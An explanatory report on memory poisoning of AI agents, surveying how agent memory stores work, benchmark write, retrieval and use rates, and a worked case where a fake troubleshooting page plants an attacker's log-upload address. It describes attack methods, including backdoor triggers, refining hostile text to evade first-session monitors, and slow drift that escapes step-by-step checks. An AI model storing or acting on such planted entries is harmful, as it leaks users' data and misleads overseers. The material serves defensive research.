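# Memory poisoning in AI agents and time limits on what they have learned to trust

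## How an agent's long-term memory works

In a memory poisoning attack, an attacker causes an AI agent to store a false or harmful note that changes what the agent does in later sessions, often long after the web page or email that carried the note is gone. Both the attack and the defences against it depend on how agents keep notes.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code editor. Besides explaining why a test fails, as a chatbot can, an agent can open the files, edit the code and rerun the test. Such a system typically adds reasoning, planning, perception, tool use and memory to the bare model, according to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

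Developers have to add long-term memory because the model itself retains nothing from one session to the next. A model's learned information is stored in its parameters, the numbers set by training, which nobody can update quickly. Everything else it uses is in the context window, the text that the calling program supplies each time it calls the model. This text consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the output of any tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its main programming interface as stateless, meaning that the caller sends the whole conversation with each request. A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation instead, but they delete it within an hour of its last use.

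A bigger context window helps the model recall things within a session, but nothing in it passes automatically to the next one (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*). Forgetting does have one advantage, which long-term memory gives up. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) observes that when an agent resets after each task, a designer can reason about safety one task at a time, because the agent behaves well if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised.

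### The memory cycle

Long-term memory is text that an agent stores outside the model and can load in later sessions. Each stored item is called an entry. In many products, the store is a folder of text files.

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Monday that a project's tests need Redis, a database program, running on the same machine. This example comes from Anthropic's documentation. The agent writes a short note to a file and adds a line about it to an index. The session ends and its context disappears. On Thursday the developer opens a new session, which loads the start of the index (up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes), and asks the agent to run the tests. The agent sees the line, opens the note and starts Redis before running them, without the developer having to repeat the instruction.

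Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe such a system with three symbols. S is the store. W is the write function, which takes the context and produces an update to the store. R is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, add G, the step in which the model generates its answer or action. With c for Monday's context, q for Thursday's request and y for what the agent then does, the cycle takes two lines:

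S′ = S ∪ W(c, S)

y = G(q, R(q, S′))

The new store S′ contains the old store plus whatever the write step W saved from Monday's session. On Thursday, the agent acts on the request and the entries that the retrieval step R returns.

The context c does not appear in the second line, so Monday's conversation can affect Thursday's session only through what W kept of it. If c contained something that should never have gone into the store, the agent has no direct way to detect that on Thursday. Time does not appear either, so the same two lines hold for an entry three days old and one two years old, unless the designer adds an expiry timer, a fixed period after which an entry lapses.

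Maintaining the store involves more than adding new entries to old ones, which is all the union sign shows. Hu and colleagues put a separate step between writing and retrieval, in which the system merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and removes entries of little use. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has to do this often because its two memory files hold only 2,200 and 1,375 characters. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, a write that would overflow a file returns an error, and the agent must shorten or remove older entries before it tries again.

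Systems also differ in which component writes to memory. In some, the model calls a memory tool. In others, such as the memory software Mem0, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep. Dash and colleagues identify four ways an entry gets written, from an explicit request to remember something to an automatic summary of a long session.

### Facts, records and procedures

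Dash and colleagues sort entries into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as the Redis note. Experience memory records past tasks and how they turned out. Procedural memory holds sets of steps, often called skills in products, that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) uses the psychologists' terms semantic, episodic and procedural memory for what is known, what happened and how to act.

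Procedures steer behaviour most directly. With a fact, the model must first work out what it implies for the current task, and may decide that it implies nothing. A record of a past task is a single precedent, which the agent may or may not copy. A procedure already lists the actions in order, so the agent only has to carry them out. It also applies to every task that matches its description, not just the one that produced it. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may distil a skill from one success and then replay it in a situation it no longer fits.

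Dash and colleagues planted harmful entries of all three kinds in Hermes without explicitly telling it to remember anything. The procedures that Hermes stored changed a later session in 61.67% of cases, the false facts in 42.12% and the false task records in 35.45%. This ordering fits the argument above, but it comes from one agent running one model, and the three sets of test cases differ in more than the kind of entry.

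In practice, these kinds of memory overlap. OpenClaw is a widely studied open-source agent, and its *Memory overview* documentation recommends recording a user's preferences as imperative directives, which turns a fact about a person into something close to an order. Ding and colleagues note that a stored preference can also silently set the default arguments of a tool call. Procedural memory is becoming more common, and *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) lists a dozen systems that turn an agent's past experience into guidelines, manuals, workflows, executable skills or similar procedures.

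### How entries reach the model

An entry on disk has no effect until something puts it into the context window. Designers have four main ways of doing this.

The simplest method is to load everything at the start. Hermes copies both of its memory files into the system prompt when a session opens and keeps that copy unchanged until the session ends. R then returns the whole store whatever the request is, so every entry is present in every session. This works only because the store is tiny, typically 8 to 15 notes about the work and 5 to 10 about the user.

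Larger memory stores need a way to select which entries to retrieve. Some systems, such as Mem0, use similarity search, in which a program converts each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts each new request in the same way and returns the few entries whose embeddings are closest to it. An entry's wording therefore affects how often it is retrieved, which an attacker who writes entries can exploit.

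A separate model can instead choose the entries that seem relevant to the request. Pulipaka and colleagues used this method in their main retrieval tests because it is closer to how the more capable deployed assistants work. A model that selects well will also load a harmful entry when that entry is relevant. In their tests, the selecting model loaded a planted entry in 90% to 98% of sessions on a related subject and in 3% to 18% of sessions on an unrelated one.

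Finally, the designer can leave entries on disk until the agent retrieves them with a search tool. Dash and colleagues compared a version of OpenClaw that worked this way with Hermes, running both on the same model. Stored harmful entries affected a follow-up session in 64.70% of cases on Hermes and 17.40% on OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap largely to Hermes's automatic snapshot. That is plausible, but the two agents also differ in their prompts and in what they choose to write down, so loading may not explain the whole gap.

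Most products now mix these methods. Claude Code loads its index at the start and opens the detailed notes on demand. OpenClaw loads two curated files at the start and searches its daily notes. Descriptions of products go out of date quickly. Pulipaka and colleagues give ChatGPT as their example of placing every memory in context, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* now describes a system that looks for relevant details when they are likely to improve a response. The system draws on past chats and a continually updated summary. The explicit list of saved memories remains as a legacy option.

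### Prompt injection

However memory entries are loaded, they join everything else in the context window. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one continuous sequence of text, with no structural boundary between the parts it should obey and the parts it should only read. Prompt injection exploits this well-known weakness. An attacker places text in material the agent will read, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. For example, an agent asked to summarise a page may also follow a command hidden in that page to send data elsewhere. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or the user's account, only a way to put text in a document, email, code repository or website that the agent is likely to open. The damage typically ends with the session if the agent has no memory, but an agent with memory may carry the text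 into later sessions as one of its own notes.

### Learned trust

An entry comes back from the store as plain text, usually without its source or date. In Hermes, the entries appear under a header that calls them "your personal notes" and shows how much space they take up, with a section sign between entries. One of Nous Research's sample entries records that the machine runs Ubuntu 22.04 and has Docker installed. Nothing in the entry shows who reported this, when, or whether anybody checked it. One reason for leaving out such details is lack of space. Nous Research's example of an entry that is too wordy begins with the date and the circumstances in which the agent learned the fact.

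Learned trust is the weight an agent gives a claim because the claim is in its memory. Dash and colleagues describe retrieved entries as trusted prior knowledge whose origin is not verified. A sentence the owner typed looks the same as one the agent picked up from a stranger's website once both are in the same block under the same header.

Storing a claim in memory can also make it sound more certain. Lin and colleagues describe a test by Mao and colleagues in which a user makes a claim in one session and the researchers question the agent in a new one. The claim sometimes sounded more confident in the stored notes than it had when the user made it. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on them less. An agent's trust in an entry therefore depends partly on how the entry is worded, not just on its place in memory.

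Lin and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues in which a sufficiently prominent memory entry overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called. Pulipaka and colleagues found that harmful entries, once loaded, changed behaviour in 60% to 89% of agent tasks on a related subject, depending on the model, but in only 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. Models mostly act on entries that look useful for the current task, which gives limited protection because an attacker will write entries that look useful.

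Some products now attach more information to memories. Claude Code records when the agent wrote a note and shows the model that time when it reads the note back, so the model can tell how old the note is but not who prompted it. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes a more thorough scheme, newer than the version that Dash and colleagues tested. The index stores each entry's origin class and timestamp in database columns that the model cannot alter by writing text, and OpenClaw wraps search results from untrusted sources in a warning. ChatGPT may list the sources of a personalised response below it, but that list is for the user to review.

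### Three rates, and one ambiguous name

A harmful entry must be stored, retrieved and used before it does any damage, and each step has its own rate. The write rate is the share of attack attempts that store a harmful entry in memory. The retrieval rate is the share of stored harmful entries that the system loads in a later session. The use rate is the share of later sessions in which a loaded harmful entry changes what the agent does. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether a stored entry carries the attacker's meaning, and whether the agent's later behaviour reflects it.

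Papers use different names for these quantities, and "attack success rate" is the least consistent. Dash and colleagues use it for the write rate. MINJA is an attack that works only by sending an agent ordinary-looking queries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) quotes its rates as over 95% for "injection success" and, on most datasets, over 70% for "attack success", which here refers to the effect on later tasks.

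| Work | Name in the work | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Injection rate | Write rate |
| | Retrieval rate | Retrieval rate |
| | Adversarial usage rate | Use rate |
| Dash and colleagues | Attack success rate | Write rate |
| | Retrieval success rate | Share of stored entries that change a later session (retrieval and use together) |
| MINJA | Injection success rate | Write rate |
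| | Attack success rate | Effect on later tasks |

Pulipaka and colleagues describe the range of 60% to 89% as a use rate in their abstract and as a retrieval rate in their introduction. Their results show that it is the use rate.

The same system can look safe or alarming depending on which rate is quoted. On agent tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the harmful entry in 6.5% of attempts when it managed its own memory. For related requests, the retrieval rate was 94% and the use rate 60%. Multiplying the three rates gives a little under 4%, close to the 3.0% at the bottom of the range that Pulipaka and colleagues report for complete attacks on such tasks, whereas the 60% alone would suggest that the agent falls for most attacks. For the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, multiplying the two rates within each class of attack and averaging the results gives about 43% for Hermes and 5%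 for OpenClaw, a much wider gap than either rate shows alone.

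## How one hostile text becomes a stored belief

Suppose a software company has an agent that handles support tickets and keeps notes from one ticket to the next. A customer reports that file syncing fails with an error code. The agent searches the web for the code and opens a page that an attacker wrote to look like a vendor's troubleshooting guide. Most of the page's advice is sound and fixes the customer's problem, but one sentence describes an address the attacker controls as an approved diagnostics service for log files. When the session ends, the agent's memory contains a short note that this address is an approved diagnostics service.

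The page reached the model as the output of a browser tool, in the same run of text as the system prompt, the ticket and the agent's existing notes. The agent, or a separate program running later, then judged the sentence about the address worth keeping. The sentence is a good candidate because it is specific, concerns the agent's job and would save time on the next similar ticket. Rewording it to save space dropped the source, so the note reads as though the company had approved the address. The memory tool then saved the note without checking it.

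No log file has left the company yet. The customer is satisfied, and a reviewer reading the transcript would conclude that the agent handled the ticket well. The note causes harm only if a later session loads it and the agent acts on it.

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, describe a similar case in which a documentation page presents an attacker's server as the official source of a software package and the agent stores the claim as an installation note. They also found that rewording can defeat an attack. Four earlier attacks on four open-source memory systems had an average write rate of 59.4%. When the attack texts were tuned to make the entries easier for later searches to find, the rate fell to 47.3%. An attack text must survive the memory software's rewording and still match a future request,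 and changes that help with one can hurt the other.

### Four ways to write an entry

The support agent's note could have come about in several ways. Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels by what triggers the write and what determines the content.

| Channel | What triggers the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text telling the agent to remember something | The instruction itself |
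| Standing policy | Any material the agent reads during a task | The model, judging the material against a policy in the system prompt |
| Summary | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model together |
| Procedure from a finished task | A new workflow, a recovered error, a correction by the user or a success | The agent's judgement that the work is reusable |

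An outsider can dictate the wording of a stored memory only through an explicit instruction. A false page, for example, would have to contain a command to remember an address, and the agent would have to treat that command as a legitimate request. The agent would then save what the command specifies without further reasoning.

If the developer has given the agent a standing policy of saving relevant or important information, the attacker only has to supply a claim that looks relevant. The page doesn't need to include a command to save it.

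Summarising, which developers call compaction, makes a long conversation short enough to keep. The claim about the address survives if the model treats it as a main point, which is more likely if the claim appears several times. Memory software that processes a whole conversation afterwards, such as Mem0, works in much the same way.

The procedure channel depends on what the agent did as well as what it read. Suppose the agent had uploaded the customer's logs to the outside address and then fixed the fault. It might treat this as a successful new workflow and write a procedure for sync failures that includes the upload. Of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, only Hermes creates procedures without being asked. When a user asks for a procedure, Dash and colleagues count the write as an explicit instruction, because the request both triggers it and sets its content.

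Hostile text can also end up in files other than the agent's notes. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests five destinations in OpenClaw and similar agents: the notes, the user profile, the standing instructions, the persona description and the installed skills. Some agents load such files into the system prompt, where a planted line looks like guidance from the agent's owner.

### Why nothing stops the write

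Dash and colleagues attribute the open channels to nine weaknesses, two of which are in the model. It cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, which is the flaw behind prompt injection in general, and it loses track of which source a claim came from when several sources share a context window. The support agent may therefore treat the stranger's page as just as credible as the company's own handbook.

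Developers' prompts can introduce two more weaknesses. A policy such as "save important information" sets no boundary that a program could enforce, and an attacker can easily write something that seems important. When developers prompt a model to summarise, they usually ask for the main points without telling it to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

The other five are in the software around the model. Typically, it saves whatever the agent decides to save without checking it, and turns finished tasks into new procedures without checking those either. All sources share one context window, so a web page can influence what the agent decides to remember about a ticket. Outside text also takes up space in that window, so an attacker can partly influence when the agent summarizes it and what it contains then. Finally, an agent that refines its own procedures treats each run without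 an error as evidence that the steps are right. An upload to the attacker's server produces no error, so the harmful step becomes more established each time the agent uses it.

The missing check is the most general of these problems because it affects all four channels in some form. A model that recognised commands better would still save a false claim that contained no command.

### Why a false fact is harder to spot than a command

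A command to an agent is recognisable because it addresses the agent, mentions its memory or tells it how to behave from now on. A troubleshooting guide for human readers has little reason to do any of this. Dash and colleagues call attacks with such markers strong-signal attacks. A weak-signal attack contains only the kind of statement the agent is supposed to save.

The sentence about the diagnostics service is a weak signal. Genuine vendors run services that accept log files, and their guides describe them in similar words, so nobody can tell from the page alone that the sentence is false. A checker would need to know which services the company has approved. The best of the four off-the-shelf detectors that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of strong-signal attacks and 43% of weak-signal ones.

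Memory can go wrong even when every record behind it is true. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave agents authentic records of successful work and changed only which records the agents kept, or the order in which the software merged them into memory. Either change could lead to harmful behaviour later. For example, the support agent may rightly skip an identity check on tickets from the company's own test machines. If its memory keeps these successes and loses the tickets where the check was necessary, the agent may start skipping the check for customers too. Checking each record for falsehoods would not reveal the problem. Pan and colleagues chose the records and their order themselves, so their experiments show that the weakness exists but do not measure how easily an outsider could exploit it.

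### The access an attacker needs

Early research on memory poisoning assumed an attacker with much more access than a web page provides. In AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can put entries directly into the store, perhaps because an outside firm hosts it or because the agent relies on a knowledge base that anyone can edit. Each planted entry contains a trigger phrase, and the agent tends to retrieve that entry when a request contains the same phrase. Otherwise it behaves almost normally. The attack worked even when fewer than one entry in a thousand was hostile. Because the attacker writes the entries, the experiment does not test whether an agent would write one itself.

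*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that removed the need for direct access. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker's queries include extra reasoning that leads the agent to substitute one item for another, such as one patient's records for a different patient's. The agent then saves its own answer as a record of past work. Over repeated queries, the attacker gradually removes the extra reasoning until the saved record resembles a normal request and is likely to match a victim's question. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded. Giving each user a separate memory would block this route, although Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still take over somebody's account.

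More recent attacks need only outside content, such as an email or a calendar invitation, which anyone can send to the user. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, argue that the earlier assumptions are impractical for a personal assistant because the attacker would need access to the memory or to the user's credentials. Dash and colleagues and Pulipaka and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker cannot read or edit the memory, cannot pose as the user and can only influence material that the agent will read. The attack therefore depends on the agent or its memory software writing the hostile content to memory, which makes the write rate an important measure of risk.

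### Two agents running the same model

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 hostile test cases and 2,997 harmless ones. Each hostile case gives the agent an ordinary task in one of seven areas, such as email, web browsing or running scripts, and places an attacker's text in the material for the task. After the session, a judging model checks the agent's memory for an entry with the attacker's meaning, and a second session tests whether that entry affects later behaviour. Both agents ran with their default settings on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

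The average write rate was 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes.

| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | Strong | 18.25% | 42.67% |
| Command that takes effect after a routine reply from the user | Strong | 67.89% | 76.00% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary keeps it | Strong | 45.10% | 85.17% |
| Plausible false fact | Weak | 8.33% | 64.50% |
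| False record of a past task | Weak | 31.67% | 73.33% |
| Harmful step in a new procedure | Weak | Does not apply | 58.33% |

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how readily each agent writes to memory. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and its small memory reaches the compaction limit sooner. The agents used the same model, so the difference has to come from the surrounding software. Leaving out the extra attack class on Hermes raises its average slightly, to about 68%, so that class doesn't explain the gap. The experiment does not separate the effect of the policy from that of the small memory.

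The support agent's false page falls into the category of plausible false facts. These attacks succeeded in one in twelve cases on OpenClaw and almost two in three on Hermes, the widest gap between the two agents. A false fact may be hard for a filter to spot, but a cautious agent often has no reason to save it, while an agent that saves freely stores it along with everything else that looks useful.

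Direct commands, which are probably what most people imagine as prompt injection, had the lowest write rate on Hermes and the second lowest on OpenClaw. Commands that waited for a routine reply from the user had much higher write rates, probably because the reply made it look as though the user had authorised the save.

Dash and colleagues acknowledge that their test has some limits. It covers one model, so the rates may not carry over to others. In the email, Slack and web browsing cases, the researchers put the hostile text next to the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool, and they told the agent to treat the block containing it as untrusted. The warning may have lowered the write rate, but the agent was also certain to see the text, which may have raised it. The rate for a case like the support agent's could therefore be higher or lower than the one measured.

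### Six models facing a stronger attack

Pulipaka and colleagues compared models instead of agents, and put more work into the attack. They paired documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories an attacker might want to plant, making 700 pairs. In 500 of these, the false memory concerned behaviour, such as a preference for a certain brand. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as where to upload exported files. The false diagnostics service is closest to this second group.

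One language model proposed a template for the hostile text, another explained why it had failed, and the two repeated the cycle. The finished template works with any document and any false memory, so an attacker wouldn't need to write a new one for each target. The table gives the write rates when the model used its own memory tool and when a separate memory manager decided what to keep.

| Model | Behaviour, own tool | Behaviour, manager | Action, own tool | Action, manager |
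|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

When using its own tool, every model stored false preferences more often than false instructions about actions, and the difference was greatest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When attacks failed, Sonnet 4.6 more often refused explicitly, while the other models more often ignored the hostile text without comment. A separate manager lowered the write rate for every model and both kinds of goal, though not always by much.

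These differences come partly from the providers' memory set-ups. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped them, GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories under set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. The set-ups differ in how they present documents, how the memory tool works and where they mark the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 remained fairly resistant to action goals even in more permissive set-ups, which the researchers think may reflect its safety training. The rates in the table are for models without extra defensive instructions, which help some models far more than others.

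The attacker's effort matters at least as much. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a simpler attack from earlier work, which hides the false memory in an invented user review. With behaviour goals and its own memory tool, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 4.2% of cases, compared with 99.8% for the refined template. DeepSeek V4-Pro stored it from the same reviews 79.0% of the time. A test using only the reviews would have made GPT-5.5 look almost immune, so a low write rate is weak evidence of resistance unless the attack was a serious one.

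Serious attacks have become cheap to produce. Li and colleagues built a program that writes test attacks, along with the files and web pages they need, and runs them against OpenClaw. More than 30% of the attacks worked, and each success cost less than $0.10. The success rate covers both attacks that plant hostile text and tests that start with the text already in place, so it doesn't measure how often hostile text gets written to memory.

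### Later models and memory systems

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) later tested a newer model in *MemHarmBench*. They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 on a shopping task in which a seller's page asked the agent to remember to rank a certain item first. The agent stored the rule in 60% of cases when the request was in text and 52.5% when it was in a picture, so a filter that reads only text would miss many successful attacks. The agent product, task and attack all differ from those that Pulipaka and colleagues used with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the two results do not show whether Claude models are becoming more or less resistant.

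In the main part of their study, Wang and colleagues told the agent to adopt a workflow convention from the material, which makes a memory write much more likely than in ordinary use. Their smaller comparisons are more useful here. When the promoted product was relevant to what the user wanted, GPT-5's write rate was 30 percentage points higher on OpenClaw and 25 points higher on Claude Code. A false claim on a page about the error in the ticket has the same advantage, because it is relevant to the user's task.

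They also found that inspecting the memory can miss poisoning. In six text cases and six picture cases, the check found no stored rule, but the agent later ranked the seller's product first. Some of these rankings may be due to chance, since agents occasionally did the same after seeing a harmless picture. The check may also have overlooked an entry, or the influence may have come through some other saved state.

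Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, varied the memory system instead. Their benchmark contains 155 runs, each a series of tasks in separate sessions, with work in an office suite, travel booking, banking and Slack. A hostile text appears once, at the end of a tool result, and the agent then carries on with its normal tasks. After each session, the memory system receives a record of everything that happened, including the tool results, and processes it in its own way. With GPT-5.6-Luna and hostile texts that the researchers had not yet refined, the write rates were:

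| Memory system | What it stores | Write rate |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 98.92% |
| Letta | Conversation history, core notes and an archive | 98.92% |
| Graphiti | Sessions, with a graph of the people, things and relations in them | 98.39% |
| Memora | Sessions, with facts and search cues | 97.85% |
| Mem0 | Facts that a model extracts from the session | 60.75% |

The four systems with the highest rates were almost certain to score high because they keep much of the session whatever it contains. Yang and colleagues also count a write as successful if only a fragment of the hostile text is stored, a looser standard than MPBench's. Mem0 stores less because a model first picks out the facts, which removes some of the hostile text. But refining the attack against feedback from a separate test environment raised Mem0's write rate to 77.42%, and the same refined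 texts reached over 90% when DeepSeek or GLM models ran the agent and its memory.

Torres and colleagues found the same pattern with different models. They sent 16 false or misleading emails and calendar invitations, such as a notice that a colleague's email address had changed, to agents built on five memory designs and four models. The write rate averaged about 98%, and only Mem0 and ExpeL, which also transforms what it reads before saving it, fell below 100%. Most of the messages contained a false statement or a polite request, the kind of text that OpenClaw seldom stored in MPBench. Being selective about what it saves doesn't protect an agent if other software saves everything.

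Extraction also has a drawback, because it can remove the evidence that the claim about the diagnostics service came from a web page. A full session record keeps that evidence.

A hostile text can enter an agent's memory even if the agent doesn't act on it when first reading it. In the runs with unrefined texts, GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the attacker's request during the original session in only 21% to 25% of cases, depending on the memory system, but the memory systems stored the text far more often. Monitoring only the agent's actions during that session would have missed most of the successful writes.

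The write step can also happen again in later sessions. Yang and colleagues left retrieved memories out of each new session record so that the system would not simply copy old entries. But when an agent acted on the hostile text, the memory system saved the resulting actions and messages. Among later sessions that retrieved any of the hostile material, 18% to 40% retrieved entries that the system had written or altered after the original session. In the support example, handling a second ticket could create a record that logs were successfully uploaded to the approved diagnostics service, this time based on the agent's own work.

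## How lasting poisoning differs from one-shot prompt injection

A support agent without memory could also have read the attacker's troubleshooting page and uploaded a customer's logs to the false diagnostics service. But the damage would have stayed within that ticket, and the attacker would have needed the agent to open the page again to affect another ticket. An agent with memory only has to read the page once for the attack to affect later tickets, although the attack then requires more steps before it does any harm.

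| | One-shot prompt injection | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Must the hostile text still be present? | Yes, in the same context window as the harmful action | No, the stored entry is enough |
| Gap between cause and harm | Within one session | Any number of sessions |
| Reach of one success | The session that read the text | Every later session that loads the entry and acts on it, including other people's if they share the memory |
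| What a monitor of one session can see | Both the hostile text and the harmful action | Often only one of the two |
| What ends the attack | The end of the session | Removing or correcting the entry |

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* that a user's message or an outside document can carry either kind of attack, so the route does not distinguish them. They compare the lasting kind to stored cross-site scripting, an old attack on websites. Someone posts a comment containing a script, the site saves it, and the browsers of later visitors run it when they open the page, possibly long after the attacker has left. The comparison is imperfect because a browser runs a stored script exactly as written, while an agent's memory software may reword an entry, later sessions may never load it, and the model may not act on it.

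### How far one success reaches

MemoryDojo lets researchers compare immediate and later harm directly. Yang and colleagues recorded whether the agent carried out the attacker's request in the session where it read the hostile text, and then checked every later session in the same run. When all the tasks in a run came from one field, such as banking, an average of 7.6 tasks followed the hostile one.

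With A-MEM, the agent obeyed the unrefined hostile text immediately in 25% of runs. It also did what the attacker wanted in 21% of later tasks, or 1.6 harmful tasks per run, over six times as many as in the original sessions. Graphiti and Mem0 had the lowest later rates but still averaged about 0.6 harmful later tasks per run, between two and three times as many as in their original sessions.

Only 17% of Letta runs had any harmful later tasks, but those runs had about seven each, compared with about three and a half in the affected A-MEM runs. Letta keeps a small set of core notes in view in every session, so hostile text that gets into them can influence the agent each time.

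In the support example, the later sessions belong to other customers, so a page the agent opened for one customer can expose the logs of others who have never dealt with the attacker. A personal assistant with a separate memory for each user would limit the damage to one person.

Yang and colleagues also ran sequences of up to 60 sessions that switched between fields. On four of the five memory systems, harmful behaviour was more common in the first ten sessions after the hostile text than beyond the thirtieth. On Letta it stayed at around 15%. They measured distance in tasks rather than elapsed time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to an entry that sits unused for a year.

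Competition from other memories made more difference. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the share of later tasks in which A-MEM and Memora retrieved hostile material fell by over 30 percentage points. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and none of its later tasks went wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing notes affected what Letta promoted to its core memory. The same attack may therefore look more dangerous on a new agent with an empty store than on one that has been working for months.

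### What a single session shows

Wang and colleagues give an example in which an imported note tells an agent to name a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries. The agent saves this as a default rule. When the user asks for a routine summary in a later session, the agent names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel, the correct one. A monitor in the first session would find a suspicious note but no misdirected payment. In the second session there would be no hostile text, only a finished task, and the monitor could detect the error only if it had the correct recipient to compare against.

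Attackers can also make the attack less noticeable in the first session. Yang and colleagues refined their hostile texts by selecting for effect on later tasks. With Mem0, the rate at which the agent obeyed immediately fell from 21% to 10%, while the share of harmful later tasks rose from 8% to 21%. Immediate obedience also fell with A-MEM and Graphiti but rose slightly with Letta and Memora. Before refinement, the agent was more likely to do what the attacker wanted in the original session than in any given later task. After refinement, it was more likely to do so in a given later task than in the original session on all five systems.

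Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a computer scientist at the University of Regina studied delayed effects. They examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each following an agent with memory through several steps. The trajectories covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The Regina researcher describes the study in an article for The Conversation that Stuff republished.

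Slow-drift and backdoor-trigger attacks could get past evaluations that judged each step separately, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next before they took effect, so an improvement between two checks doesn't mean the danger has passed. The researchers recommend testing agents over a whole sequence of interactions. The article gives no success rates and doesn't name the models or memory systems, so it is evidence that delayed attacks can evade step-by-step checks, but not of how often they do.

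Sometimes a monitor has no single entry to catch. According to Lin and colleagues, an accumulated cluster of slightly biased records may cause an agent's behaviour to drift long before any one record would trigger a safety classifier.

The missing evidence also makes it harder to stop the attack. Someone who investigates a leaked log file and finds nothing hostile in that session's transcript may reasonably blame the model. But retraining or replacing the model would leave the poisoned entry in place, since the memory store is outside the model. Taking down the attacker's page would prevent new poisoning but wouldn't remove the existing entry. Closing the session doesn't help either. After the agent had read the hostile content, Xie and colleagues ended the session, discarded the conversation and kept only the stored state. They then gave the agent a clean request in a new session, and many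 of the attacks still worked.

### Three steps that must all succeed

A one-shot injection needs the model to obey once, whereas a poisoned memory has to be written, retrieved and used. If W, R and U stand for success at the three steps, the chance that one hostile text affects a given later session is

P(W and R and U) = P(W) × P(R | W) × P(U | W and R)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the three terms are the write, retrieval and use rates. They have to be conditional because if the use rate included sessions in which the entry never loaded, the product would count those failures twice.

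Xie and colleagues published all three rates along with the measured end-to-end result. Their benchmark has 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance, run on an agent similar to OpenClaw. The hostile content could persist in memory, in workspace files or in data kept by the agent's tools, so the figures cover more than memory entries. In the shopping cases, two of the five models compare as follows:

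| Model | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Use rate | Product | Measured end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% | 28.4% |

The final figures are fairly close, but the models differed at each stage. GLM-5.1 stored the hostile content in just over a third of cases, then acted on it every time a later session loaded it. Llama-3.1-8B stored almost everything but acted on less than half of what it loaded. That may reflect limited ability more than caution, since it is a small model and could have failed to follow what it had stored.

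Across all models and fields, the average rates were 77.4%, 86.3% and 64.6%. Their product is 43.2%, slightly above the measured 41.9%, because multiplying averages isn't the same as averaging the products. Attacks that aimed to plant false facts succeeded end to end in 73.6% of cases, those that aimed to change the agent's actions in 35.5%, and those that aimed to shift its preferences in 6.8%.

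MemoryDojo shows how an attack can fail at the middle step, retrieval. Graphiti stored some of the hostile text in 98% of runs but retrieved any of it in only 33% of later tasks. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had saved the text word for word. But its search returns facts about how people and things are related, and those facts did not include the hostile instruction.

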